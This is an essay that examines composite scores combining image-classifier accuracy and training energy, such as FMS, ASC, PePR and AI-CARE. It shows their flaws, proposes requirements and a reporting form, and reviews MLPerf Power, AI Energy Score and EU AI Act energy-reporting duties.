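Their reason for the fifth power is also doubtful. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% is harder than raising it from 30% to 40%, but each gain avoids ten errors per 100 images. If the later gain takes more effort, the electricity figure already includes much of that effort. Rewarding the network again for difficulty makes sense only if the later errors also do more harm.

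### FMS and its free parameter

Li and colleagues avoid the logarithm in their own score, the F-Measure on Sustainability (FMS). They first turn energy into a number between 0 and 1, and then take its harmonic mean with performance P:

G = exp(−α × kWh)

FMS = 2 × P × G / (P + G)

G is close to 1 for a network that uses very little energy and falls toward 0 as energy rises. As in F1, the harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values. A network with P = 0.9 and G = 0.1 scores 0.18, while one with P = 0.5 and G = 0.5 scores 0.5.

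The parameter α determines how quickly energy lowers the score, and therefore the exchange rate between accuracy and energy. Li and colleagues publish two FMS values for GcViT-base, 26.58% and 40.07%, with the same dataset, accuracy and energy. Solving the formula for α gives about 1.30 for the first value and 0.95 for the second. Swin scored 39.20% in the same experiments, so GcViT-base is far behind Swin with the first value and slightly ahead with the second.

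The cause is probably the way they set α. For image classification, they set it to 100 times the energy, in kilowatt-hours, that the network has used by its 100th batch. Each network therefore has a different α, and the score penalises higher energy use per batch twice, through α and through the network's total energy. Their animal pose experiment has the same problem. The published figures imply an α of 1.6 for ResNet-50 and 2.3 for ResNet-101. With an α of 1.6 for both, ResNet-101 would have scored about 0.47 instead of 0.31.

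This rule can even give the higher score to the network that uses more energy. Suppose two networks have the same accuracy. The first uses 0.01 kWh in its first 100 batches and 0.8 kWh in total, so its α is 1 and its G is 0.45. The second uses half as much energy per batch but trains for longer and uses 1 kWh in total. Its α is 0.5 and its G is 0.61, so it gets the higher FMS despite using 25% more energy.

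Measuring energy in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours distorts the scores even more. Both α and the total become 1,000 times as large, so the exponent becomes a million times as large and nearly every network scores zero.

Using a single α for all networks, and converting it whenever the unit changes, would fix these faults, but the value chosen would still need a justification. With the value of 0.79 implied for GcViT-tiny, even a perfect classifier that used as much energy as GcViT-base would score only 0.49, well below GcViT-tiny's 0.78. With a shared α below about 0.017, GcViT-base scores higher than GcViT-tiny. The choice of α therefore determines which of these two networks ranks higher, whereas Li and colleagues found that changing α didn't alter the order of two pose networks.

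FMS also has no minimum for performance. The program that always answers "positive" has a G of almost 1 and an FMS of 0.80, which is higher than GcViT-tiny's. Li and colleagues' results include a credit-card fraud detector with an AUROC of 51.70%, barely better than guessing, that gets an FMS of 68.16%. A better detector got 82.00% on the same task, so FMS ranked the two sensibly, but someone who saw only the 68.16% might think it was a respectable result.

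### ASC and the energy cutoff

The Area under the Sustainability Curve (ASC), also by Li and colleagues, uses the whole training run. They test the network repeatedly during training and plot its performance against the energy it has used so far. They then scale the energy axis to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the area under the curve:

ASC ≈ sum over N intervals of (share of the energy used in the interval) × (performance at its end)

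ASC is the average performance during training, weighted by energy. A network that learns quickly scores high because its accuracy is high for most of the energy budget.

The scaling needs a common cutoff. If each run's energy axis ended at its own total, a network that used 1,000 times as much energy but learned in the same pattern would get the same ASC. Li and colleagues end the axis at 1 kWh for every classifier. GcViT-base reached its best accuracy, 90.40%, at 1.4348 kWh, so that result can't have contributed to its ASC of 0.77.

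The choice of cutoff implicitly sets how much weight the score gives to accuracy relative to energy. Suppose one network has 80% accuracy throughout training, and another has 60% for the first 0.5 kWh and 90% after that. With a cutoff of 1 kWh, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.75. With a cutoff of 2 kWh, the first still scores 0.80, but the second scores 0.825. A later cutoff therefore favours networks that keep improving. Li and colleagues found that GcViT gained more from a later cutoff than Swin or EfficientNet did.

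A user normally deploys the finished network and gets no benefit from the accuracy it had halfway through training. ASC would suit someone who may have to stop training at any moment, for example on a shared machine. For someone who knows the budget in advance, the final accuracy is more useful than the average during training.

The published scores also change with N, the number of intervals. On ImageNet, GcViT ranks first of three networks at N = 10, Swin is narrowly first at N = 100, and GcViT is last at N = 500. More intervals should only approximate the same area more closely, so Swin's fall from 0.79 at N = 100 to 0.22 at N = 500 suggests a fault in the calculation, perhaps intervals with no recorded accuracy. Li and colleagues instead attribute the changes in ranking to lighter networks gaining from a finer evaluation.

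### Scores that depend on the other models

Another group of scores compares each model with the others in the same test. Selvan, Pepin and colleagues (2024), in *PePR*, use

PePR = P / (1 + R)

where R is 0 for the model that uses the least energy in the comparison, 1 for the one that uses the most, and proportionally in between for the rest. They tested 131 pretrained classifiers on three sets of medical images. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, the most accurate network scored 96.05% with 106 watt-hours, and a much smaller one scored 95.39% with 9. That gap is about four of the 624 test pictures. Their PePR scores were 0.58 and 0.91.

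Comparing two models always halves the score of the one that uses more energy, whether it uses 1% more or 1,000 times as much. Selvan and colleagues note that random guessing on a balanced two-class task scores 0.5. A perfect classifier gets the same score if it uses the most energy in its comparison.

Santosh, Baride and Rizk (2026), in *AI-CARE*, add performance and carbon emissions instead of dividing:

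score = α × P′ + (1 − α) × (1 − C′)

P′ and C′ are performance and emissions, each rescaled so that the lowest value in the comparison is 0 and the highest is 1. The default α is 0.5. If emissions are proportional to training energy, GcViT-tiny and GcViT-base each score 0.5, as would any pair in which one model is more accurate and the other uses less energy.

Adding a third model can reverse the order of the first two, even though neither has changed. Suppose we add a hypothetical network with 91.4% accuracy that uses 100 kWh. Next to that, the difference in energy between the two GcViTs almost disappears, and GcViT-base scores 0.78 against 0.50 for GcViT-tiny. Under PePR, tiny had led by 0.89 to 0.45, but base now leads narrowly, by 0.895 to 0.890. *Smart but Costly?* (2025), which rates language models from 1 to 5, also normalises accuracy and energy across the tested models, so its ratings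 could shift in the same way.

A printed weight doesn't always mean what it appears to. Yang and Adámek propose

score = 100 − (W × E/N + (1 − W) × (100 − A))

where A is accuracy in per cent, E is energy, N is the highest energy among the models and W is the weight on energy. With W = 0.5, the two goals seem equally important. But E/N runs only from 0 to 1, while the error rate runs from 0 to 100, so using the most energy of all lowers the score by no more than a single point of accuracy does. For the two GcViTs, the formula as printed gives 94.4 to tiny and 94.7 to base. If E/N ran from 0 to 100 as well, the scores would be 78.6 and 45.2.

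### The case for a single number

Someone can accept most of these objections and still want a composite score. A table that lists accuracy and energy separately often shows no clear winner, while a single number lets a contest award a prize or a developer sort a list. The plant-disease study defends its ratio as simplified but easy to rank by. Gowda and colleagues call SAM imperfect but think it will encourage people to develop more efficient models. Selvan and colleagues want to shift attention toward networks that researchers with little equipment can train, and ranking by accuracy alone won't do that.

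The low-power contest gives this argument some support. Its winning score rose about 24-fold between 2015 and 2018. The winners' precision rose from 0.030 to 0.183 while their energy use fell from 1.63 to 0.41 watt-hours, even though the number of photographs quadrupled after the first year. Graphics cards and detection networks also improved over those years, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole gain. But the rule gave teams a reason to reduce energy use, which the main ImageNet contest did not.

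A combined score also encourages people to optimize for whatever its formula rewards. In the 2018 contest, the winner of the unrestricted track had a precision of 0.183 and used 0.41 watt-hours, beating a system that had a precision of 0.375 and used 0.95 watt-hours. That may be the right result for a drone with a tiny battery, but for most other purposes, twice the precision would be well worth an extra half watt-hour.

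A ranking can also use a fixed limit instead of a ratio. In another track, the organisers allowed 30 milliseconds per picture on a particular phone and ranked entries by how many pictures they classified correctly. The track attracted 128 submissions, and the best was 3.1% more accurate than the previous state of the art within that limit. The plant-disease study describes the same approach for energy, choosing the set-up with the highest F1 below a fixed cap. In its results, the best choice is a MobileNet with an F1 of 0.865 under a cap of 200 watt-hours, and a ResNet-50 with 0.894 under a cap of 400. The cap is easy to understand, and anyone who disagrees with it can choose another.

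### What a sound score needs

These failures point to four requirements.

- **Independence from units.** Electricity is the same in joules and kilowatt-hours, so changing the unit must not change the order.
- **Monotonicity.** If two networks use the same energy, the more accurate one should score at least as high, and if they are equally accurate, so should the one that uses less energy.
- **A stated exchange rate.** A reader should be able to find out how many kilowatt-hours the score accepts for a point of accuracy. That rate must not depend on which other models happen to be in the comparison.
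- **A minimum acceptable performance.** No saving in energy should make up for a classifier that is too inaccurate to use.

| Score | Independent of units | Monotonic | Exchange rate stated | Minimum performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or F1 / energy | Yes, for rankings | Yes | No | No |
| Sustainability Index | Yes, for rankings | Yes | Only as exponents | No |
| Kappa–Energy Index | Yes, for rankings | Yes, above chance level | No | Only that guessing scores 0 |
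| SAM | No | No | No | No |
| FMS, with Li's rule for α | No | No | No | No |
| ASC | Yes, if the cutoff is converted | Not for gains after the cutoff | No | No |
| PePR | Yes | Yes | No, it varies with the other models | No |
| AI-CARE score | Yes | Yes | Only as a weight between relative values | No |

The problem in the last column is the easiest to fix, since a minimum quality requirement can be added to any of these scores. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) applies a quality gate to language models so that a low-energy set-up with poor results isn't overrated. For the exchange rate, publishing the weights is a good first step. *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks* (2023) publishes its weights, including 0.5 for F1 within its measure of quality, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the result.

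A simple formula can meet all four requirements:

score = 100 × P − energy / c, for networks with P of at least P_min

Here c is the number of kilowatt-hours that one point of performance is worth, and P_min is the lowest performance the user would accept. If P_min is 85%, both GcViTs pass. With c = 0.5 kWh per point, GcViT tiny scores 88.1 and GcViT base scores 87.5. With c = 1, tiny scores 88.6 and base scores 89.0. Their order changes at about 0.71 kWh per point, which is the extra energy base uses for each point of performance it gains over tiny.

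The choice of c depends on the other inputs to the break-even calculation, so accuracy and energy figures alone are not enough to set it. Two users with different inputs might therefore rank the same two networks in opposite orders. A published score with a fixed c would mislead some readers unless the accuracy and energy appear beside it.

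## What to report alongside a model's score

When researchers report accuracy and measured energy separately, readers can decide for themselves how many kilowatt-hours a point of accuracy is worth. They can calculate any composite score from the two numbers, but can't recover the two numbers from a composite. If they have both numbers for two networks, they can also calculate how much energy each extra point of accuracy took. With more measurements, researchers can report a Pareto front, the energy needed to reach a target accuracy, or the best accuracy within an energy limit, which give readers information that one pair of numbers per network doesn't.

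### Energy per extra point

The marginal energy per point is the extra energy divided by the extra accuracy. For GcViT-tiny and GcViT-base, as trained by Li and colleagues, it is

(1.4348 − 0.4561) / (90.40 − 89.03) = 0.9787 / 1.37 ≈ 0.71 kWh per point

At 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each extra point cost 21 cents. Dividing GcViT-base's total energy by its accuracy gives 0.016 kWh per point, about 45 times less than each extra point took. That average is the wrong figure for choosing between the two networks, because GcViT-tiny already provides the first 89 points.

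Small errors in accuracy can change the marginal energy a lot. If both energy readings were off by 2.5%, the marginal energy would change by at most about 5%. But if both accuracies were off by half a point, the accuracy gap could be anywhere from 0.37 to 2.37 points, and the marginal energy anywhere from 0.41 to 2.6 kWh per point. When the gap might be zero, the marginal energy has no upper limit, so researchers can report only a lower limit.

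The stopping rule also affects the energy figure. Li and colleagues counted the energy up to the point where each network did best on the test set. A developer can't know in advance when that point will come and would normally train past it to make sure, so the figure for two complete runs could be quite different.

Sometimes the network that uses more energy is also less accurate, as ConvNeXt-Tiny was compared with EfficientNet-B0 in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*. The formula then gives a negative number, which is easy to misread as a saving. It is clearer to say that the extra energy did not improve accuracy.

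### Building a front from repeated runs

Seven networks form 21 pairs, most of which aren't worth comparing. A Pareto front narrows them down. Of the seven networks that Cortes and colleagues trained, only MobileNetV3-Small, MobileNetV3-Large and EfficientNet-B0 are on the front. The marginal energy per point of top-5 accuracy is 0.13 kWh from MobileNetV3-Small to MobileNetV3-Large and 0.14 kWh from MobileNetV3-Large to EfficientNet-B0. These numbers illustrate how to use a front, but the accuracies behind them are doubtful.

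When scores and energy vary between runs, researchers can build a front in three steps:

1. Train each network several times with different random seeds, in random order, after deciding which runs will count as failures.
2. Average each network's scores and energy, and add the energy of its failed runs to the total.
3. Draw the front through the averages and test how stable it is by resampling.

Resampling, or bootstrapping, imitates a repeat of the experiment. If a network had ten runs, the researcher draws ten at random from them, allowing the same run to come up more than once. The researcher does this for every network, recalculates the averages and the front, and repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times. A network that is on the front 990 times almost certainly belongs there, but one that is on it 600 times might not.

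NASNet Mobile was not on the Pareto front that del Rey and colleagues drew from individual runs, but it would be on one drawn from averages. On the desktop, it had a higher mean F1 than MobileNet V2 but used more energy per image, and every other network with an equal or higher mean F1 used more energy than NASNet Mobile. The published plot showed total energy and covered both machines, which may explain part of the difference. Lucky MobileNet V2 runs probably explain the rest.

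The number of runs also affects which networks appear on the front. If F1 scores follow a normal distribution with the published averages and standard deviations, then with one run of each network, MobileNet V2 would score at least as high as NASNet Mobile about a quarter of the time, and NASNet Mobile would wrongly drop off the front. With three runs of each, this would happen about an eighth of the time, and with 30, almost never.

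### Differences within the noise

A rough 95% margin for the difference between two average scores is

margin = 2 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of a network's scores and n is its number of runs. For MobileNet V2 and VGG-16, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.001 and 30 runs each, the margin is 0.0055. A gap of 0.0134 in F1 is well outside it. With three runs each, the margin would be at least 0.017, and the same gap could be chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

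Two networks may still differ in accuracy when the gap between their scores is smaller than the margin. If the larger network scores 0.2 points higher, with a margin of 0.5, it could be up to 0.7 points better or 0.3 points worse. If even a 0.7-point gain wouldn't justify the extra energy, a developer can choose the smaller network without more runs; otherwise, more runs are worthwhile.

The test set adds a separate kind of noise. EfficientNet-B0 classified about 120 more of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly than EfficientNet-B1, a lead of 0.24 percentage points. With a test set this large, that is probably a real difference between the two trained networks. But testing on more images can't show whether the networks would rank in the same order after a second training run.

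Energy use is especially hard to measure accurately for short workloads and for trials run back to back, according to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter of March 2026. A graphics card that is still hot from one run may draw more power in the next, so averaging many such runs wouldn't remove the error. Del Rey and colleagues randomised the order of their runs so that a gradual change in conditions wouldn't favour one network.

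### Targets and budgets

A graph of score against cumulative training energy lets readers find the energy needed to reach a target score and the best score available within an energy budget.

MLPerf Training, a benchmark suite from the industry group MLCommons, mainly reports how long training takes to reach a target accuracy, not how much energy it uses. In its image classification test, a run ended when ResNet-50 reached 75.90% accuracy on ImageNet. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, submitters repeat each test a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. Even then, results on the imaging tests vary by very roughly 2.5% either way.

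A network can look efficient merely because its developers stopped training early, which reversed a ranking in Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher's LeNet experiments. Measuring the energy each network uses to reach a common target prevents this. But some runs may never reach the target, and leaving them out makes an unreliable network look better than it is. If 24 of 30 runs reach the target using 1 kWh each, and the other six use 2 kWh each before the developer gives up, the energy per successful run is (24 + 12) / 24 = 1.5 kWh, not 1.

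The energy needed to train the same network to the same target can also vary widely with the number of processors used. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) reports that using 64 times as many processors to train the language model Llama 2 70B cut training time by 93% but raised energy use 3.8-fold. An energy-to-target figure therefore needs the number of processors beside it.

Energy budgets suit someone with a fixed allowance, such as a student with a monthly quota on a shared machine. With 0.5 kWh, the student could train GcViT-tiny but not GcViT-base. With 1.4348 kWh, the student could train GcViT-base once, or train GcViT-tiny three times and use the extra runs to improve its settings. A fair budget covers those trial runs as well as the final one.

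The curve from one training run can't accurately show what a network would score at every energy budget, because developers usually lower the learning rate on a schedule planned for the whole run. A run planned for 10 kWh and cut off at 1 kWh will probably score lower than one planned for 1 kWh. Researchers who want to recommend a network for a small budget should train it on a schedule planned for that budget.

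### A short reporting form

The form below has ten entries, filled in for ConvNeXt-Tiny from the experiment by Cortes and colleagues. They measured only training, so the last entry comes from AI Energy Score, a public rating of inference energy.

| Entry | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Error that the entry prevents |
|---|---|---|
| F1 and its spread | Not given; top-5 accuracy of 96.06% in one run | Taking a lucky run for a better network |
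| Training energy | 2.579 kWh | Guessing energy from size or operation count |
| Components measured | Two graphics cards | Comparing a GPU reading with a wall-meter reading |
| Hardware | Two Tesla P100s with 16 GB each | Blaming the network for an unsuitable machine |
| Batch and image size | 64 per card; 224 × 224 pixels | Taking smaller images for a more efficient network |
| Epochs and stopping rule | 40 epochs of 10,000 images, fixed in advance | Comparing a short run with a complete one |
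| Runs, including tuning | One, with no search for better settings | Leaving out most of a project's energy |
| Pretraining | Not stated | Crediting a short run with what a longer one taught the network |
| Operations per image | 8.911 GFLOPs, apparently at two per MAC | Making a network look half its size |
| Energy per classified image | 1.6 joules on an H100 | Choosing a network that saves energy in training and wastes it in use |

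The energy section of the form is nearly complete, but the score section has more gaps. Even a one-word entry under "pretraining" would resolve much of the doubt about the 96.06% score.

Two tables can list different FLOP counts for the same network because they use different counting conventions. "A ConvNet for the 2020s" lists 4.5 GFLOPs for ConvNeXt-T, with each multiply-accumulate (MAC) counted as one operation. Counting each MAC as two operations would give 9 GFLOPs.

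Energy per classified image should be reported separately because training energy doesn't predict it well. On the H100, MobileNet V2 used 0.41 watt-hours to classify 1,000 images, ResNet-50 used 0.39 and ConvNeXt-Tiny used 0.45. Yet ResNet-50 used more energy than MobileNet V2 in training on both of del Rey's machines. The three inference figures are probably so close because small networks leave most of such a large card idle. At ConvNeXt-Tiny's rate, inference would use as much energy as the training run after about 5.7 million images, although the two measurements come from very different cards.

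A table of energy figures alone can be nearly useless. CodeCarbon's *Model Comparisons* lists 1.7 kWh for training ViT Tiny and 237.6 kWh for ViT Huge, along with the GPUs and training times, but no accuracy, dataset or number of epochs. ViT Huge used about 140 times as much energy, but readers can't tell from the table whether it was more accurate.

### What existing schemes cover

MLPerf Power is the most thorough of the current schemes. Tschand and colleagues require measurements of the whole system, because the processor, network and graphics cards are busy at different stages. For most inference tests, participants use a certified external power meter. For training, where a cluster may contain thousands of cards, they use the cluster's built-in monitoring equipment and may estimate the power of network switches if they document how.

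The rules leave out data preparation, storage servers and cooling outside the server. Leaving out external cooling slightly favours liquid-cooled servers that rely on pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building, because an air-cooled server's fans count toward its energy.

Very few participants have measured training energy. Of the 1,841 results that Tschand and colleagues analysed, 12 were for training. Kanter's *Congratulations to MLPerf Training on new benchmarks, results and power measurement* announced the first such results in June 2024, in a round of more than 200 results in all.

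MLPerf is also of little use for choosing a classifier today. Its image classification test last appeared in version 4.1 of the training suite. MLCommons (2026) announced the results of version 6.0 in June, and the seven tests that NVIDIA lists from that round cover language models, image generation and recommendations. Even the old test mostly compared machines. A second division allowed other networks, but everyone in the main division had to train ResNet-50, so those results could show which server trained it fastest but not whether a buyer should train a smaller network.

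AI Energy Score covers classifiers. Its organisers run each one on 1,000 pictures drawn from three datasets, including ImageNet and a set of food photographs, and publish the energy the graphics card uses. They leave accuracy to the user. They also leave out training, which del Rey and colleagues attribute to the lack of standardised, verifiable data on training energy. The organisers also consider training energy hard to verify, though fairly easy to measure, because outsiders have to trust the developer's figures. They chose inference because its energy use varies more with hardware and how the model is used, so it had a greater need for a standard test.

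Watt-hours are more useful than the scheme's ratings of one to five stars, which divide the range between the lowest and highest energy into five equal bands. Among the 23 classifiers, the range runs from 0.30 to 2.64 watt-hours per 1,000 images. Nine networks get five stars, although one of them uses 2.5 times as much energy as another. If the organisers removed the two networks that use the most energy, BEiT-base would fall from five stars to four even if its own reading stayed the same. All 23 readings date from February 2025, although the organisers plan updates about every six months and added language models in December 2025.

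Hugging Face, a website where developers share trained models, has a field for training emissions on each model's description page, called a model card. Developers can enter grams of CO2 equivalent, how they obtained the figure, the hardware, the location and whether the run was pretraining or fine-tuning. But a reader who sees emissions without energy use might mistake a cleaner grid for a more efficient network. For example, ConvNeXt-Tiny's 2.579 kWh would cause about 1 kilogram of emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and 0.1 kilograms on one that emits 40.

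The Software Carbon Intensity specification, from the Green Software Foundation, applies to any software:

SCI = (E × I + M) / R

Software Carbon Intensity is (E × I + M) / R, where E is energy, I is emissions per kilowatt-hour, M is a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R is the number of units of useful work. Including M is an advantage over most energy reports, because manufacturing emissions can outweigh those avoided by saving electricity. But the developer chooses the unit of work, and emissions per training run can rank two networks differently from emissions per million classified images. The score includes accuracy only if the developer defines the unit as a correctly classified image.

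ISO/IEC TR 20226, published in 2025, outlines the environmental effects of AI systems over their life cycle. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements, so developers can't comply with it as they would with a standard. Del Rey and colleagues describe both this report and the Software Carbon Intensity specification as still emerging and little used in practice.

### Legal duties

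The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some energy reporting, but very little of it concerns image classifiers. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose AI models have had to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and show it to regulators on request. The Act defines these models by their ability to perform a wide range of tasks, which a classifier for chess squares or dog breeds can't do.

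A pretrained vision network such as DINOv3 is a harder case because people use it for many tasks, but it would probably fall outside the duty too. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use two rough criteria: more than 10²³ operations in training, and the ability to generate language, images or video. DINOv3 generates none of these. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are also mostly exempt from this documentation.

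Some classifiers, such as those in certain medical devices, count as high-risk systems under the Act. Their technical documentation must include the computing resources used in development but need not include energy use. Separate EU rules require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report the energy each site uses, without breaking it down by model.

Buyers can ask for more than the law requires. AI Energy Score's sample contract terms require a supplier to provide either the score or detailed energy figures, and to tell the buyer if a model's efficiency changes substantially. A hospital buying a classifier could also require the ten entries on the form in its contract.

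### Adoption and the burden on small teams

In March 2023, fewer than 1% of the 170,000 models on Hugging Face had voluntarily reported emissions, according to a count that del Rey and colleagues cite. They think one reason is that tracking tools often require developers to change their training scripts or use a particular platform. AI Energy Score avoids this problem for open models because its organisers run the tests themselves. But it began with only 166 models across ten tasks (Hugging Face, *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*), a tiny share of those available.

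Most of the form takes little work. A developer already knows the hardware, batch size, image size, number of epochs and pretrained weights, and can write them down in a few minutes. Recording the graphics card's power once a second adds almost nothing to the energy of a run. A small team can skip MLPerf Power's certified meters and outside review if it states which components it measured.

The main burden is repeating the training runs, mostly because of the time it takes. ConvNeXt-Tiny took 10.6 hours to train, so thirty runs would take 13 days and use 77 kWh of electricity, which would cost about 23 euros. Five runs would take a little over two days and cost about 4 euros. A student with one GPU may be able to wait two days, but probably not 13.

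The number of runs should depend on the claim. A team that only wants to describe its classifier can report one run and say so. A team that recommends one network over another because of a half-point gain needs enough runs to show that the gain is real. A large laboratory that publishes weights for thousands of users has the least excuse for leaving entries blank, because outsiders find its total energy the hardest to estimate and the most useful to know.

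A completed form mostly benefits other teams. Someone who finds one for a similar task and card can rule out a network without training it. The developer who filled it in gains little directly, which probably explains some of the low adoption. Conferences and journals could raise adoption by requiring the form with each submission and accepting "not measured" as an answer, so that a lack of equipment doesn't exclude anyone.

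Published power logs would also make the figures easier to check. Del Rey and colleagues want developers to release these logs with their models, and note that CodeCarbon records only cumulative energy, so it doesn't show how power changes during a run. For older models without logs, developers can reasonably project energy use from a few measured epochs if they label the result as an estimate.
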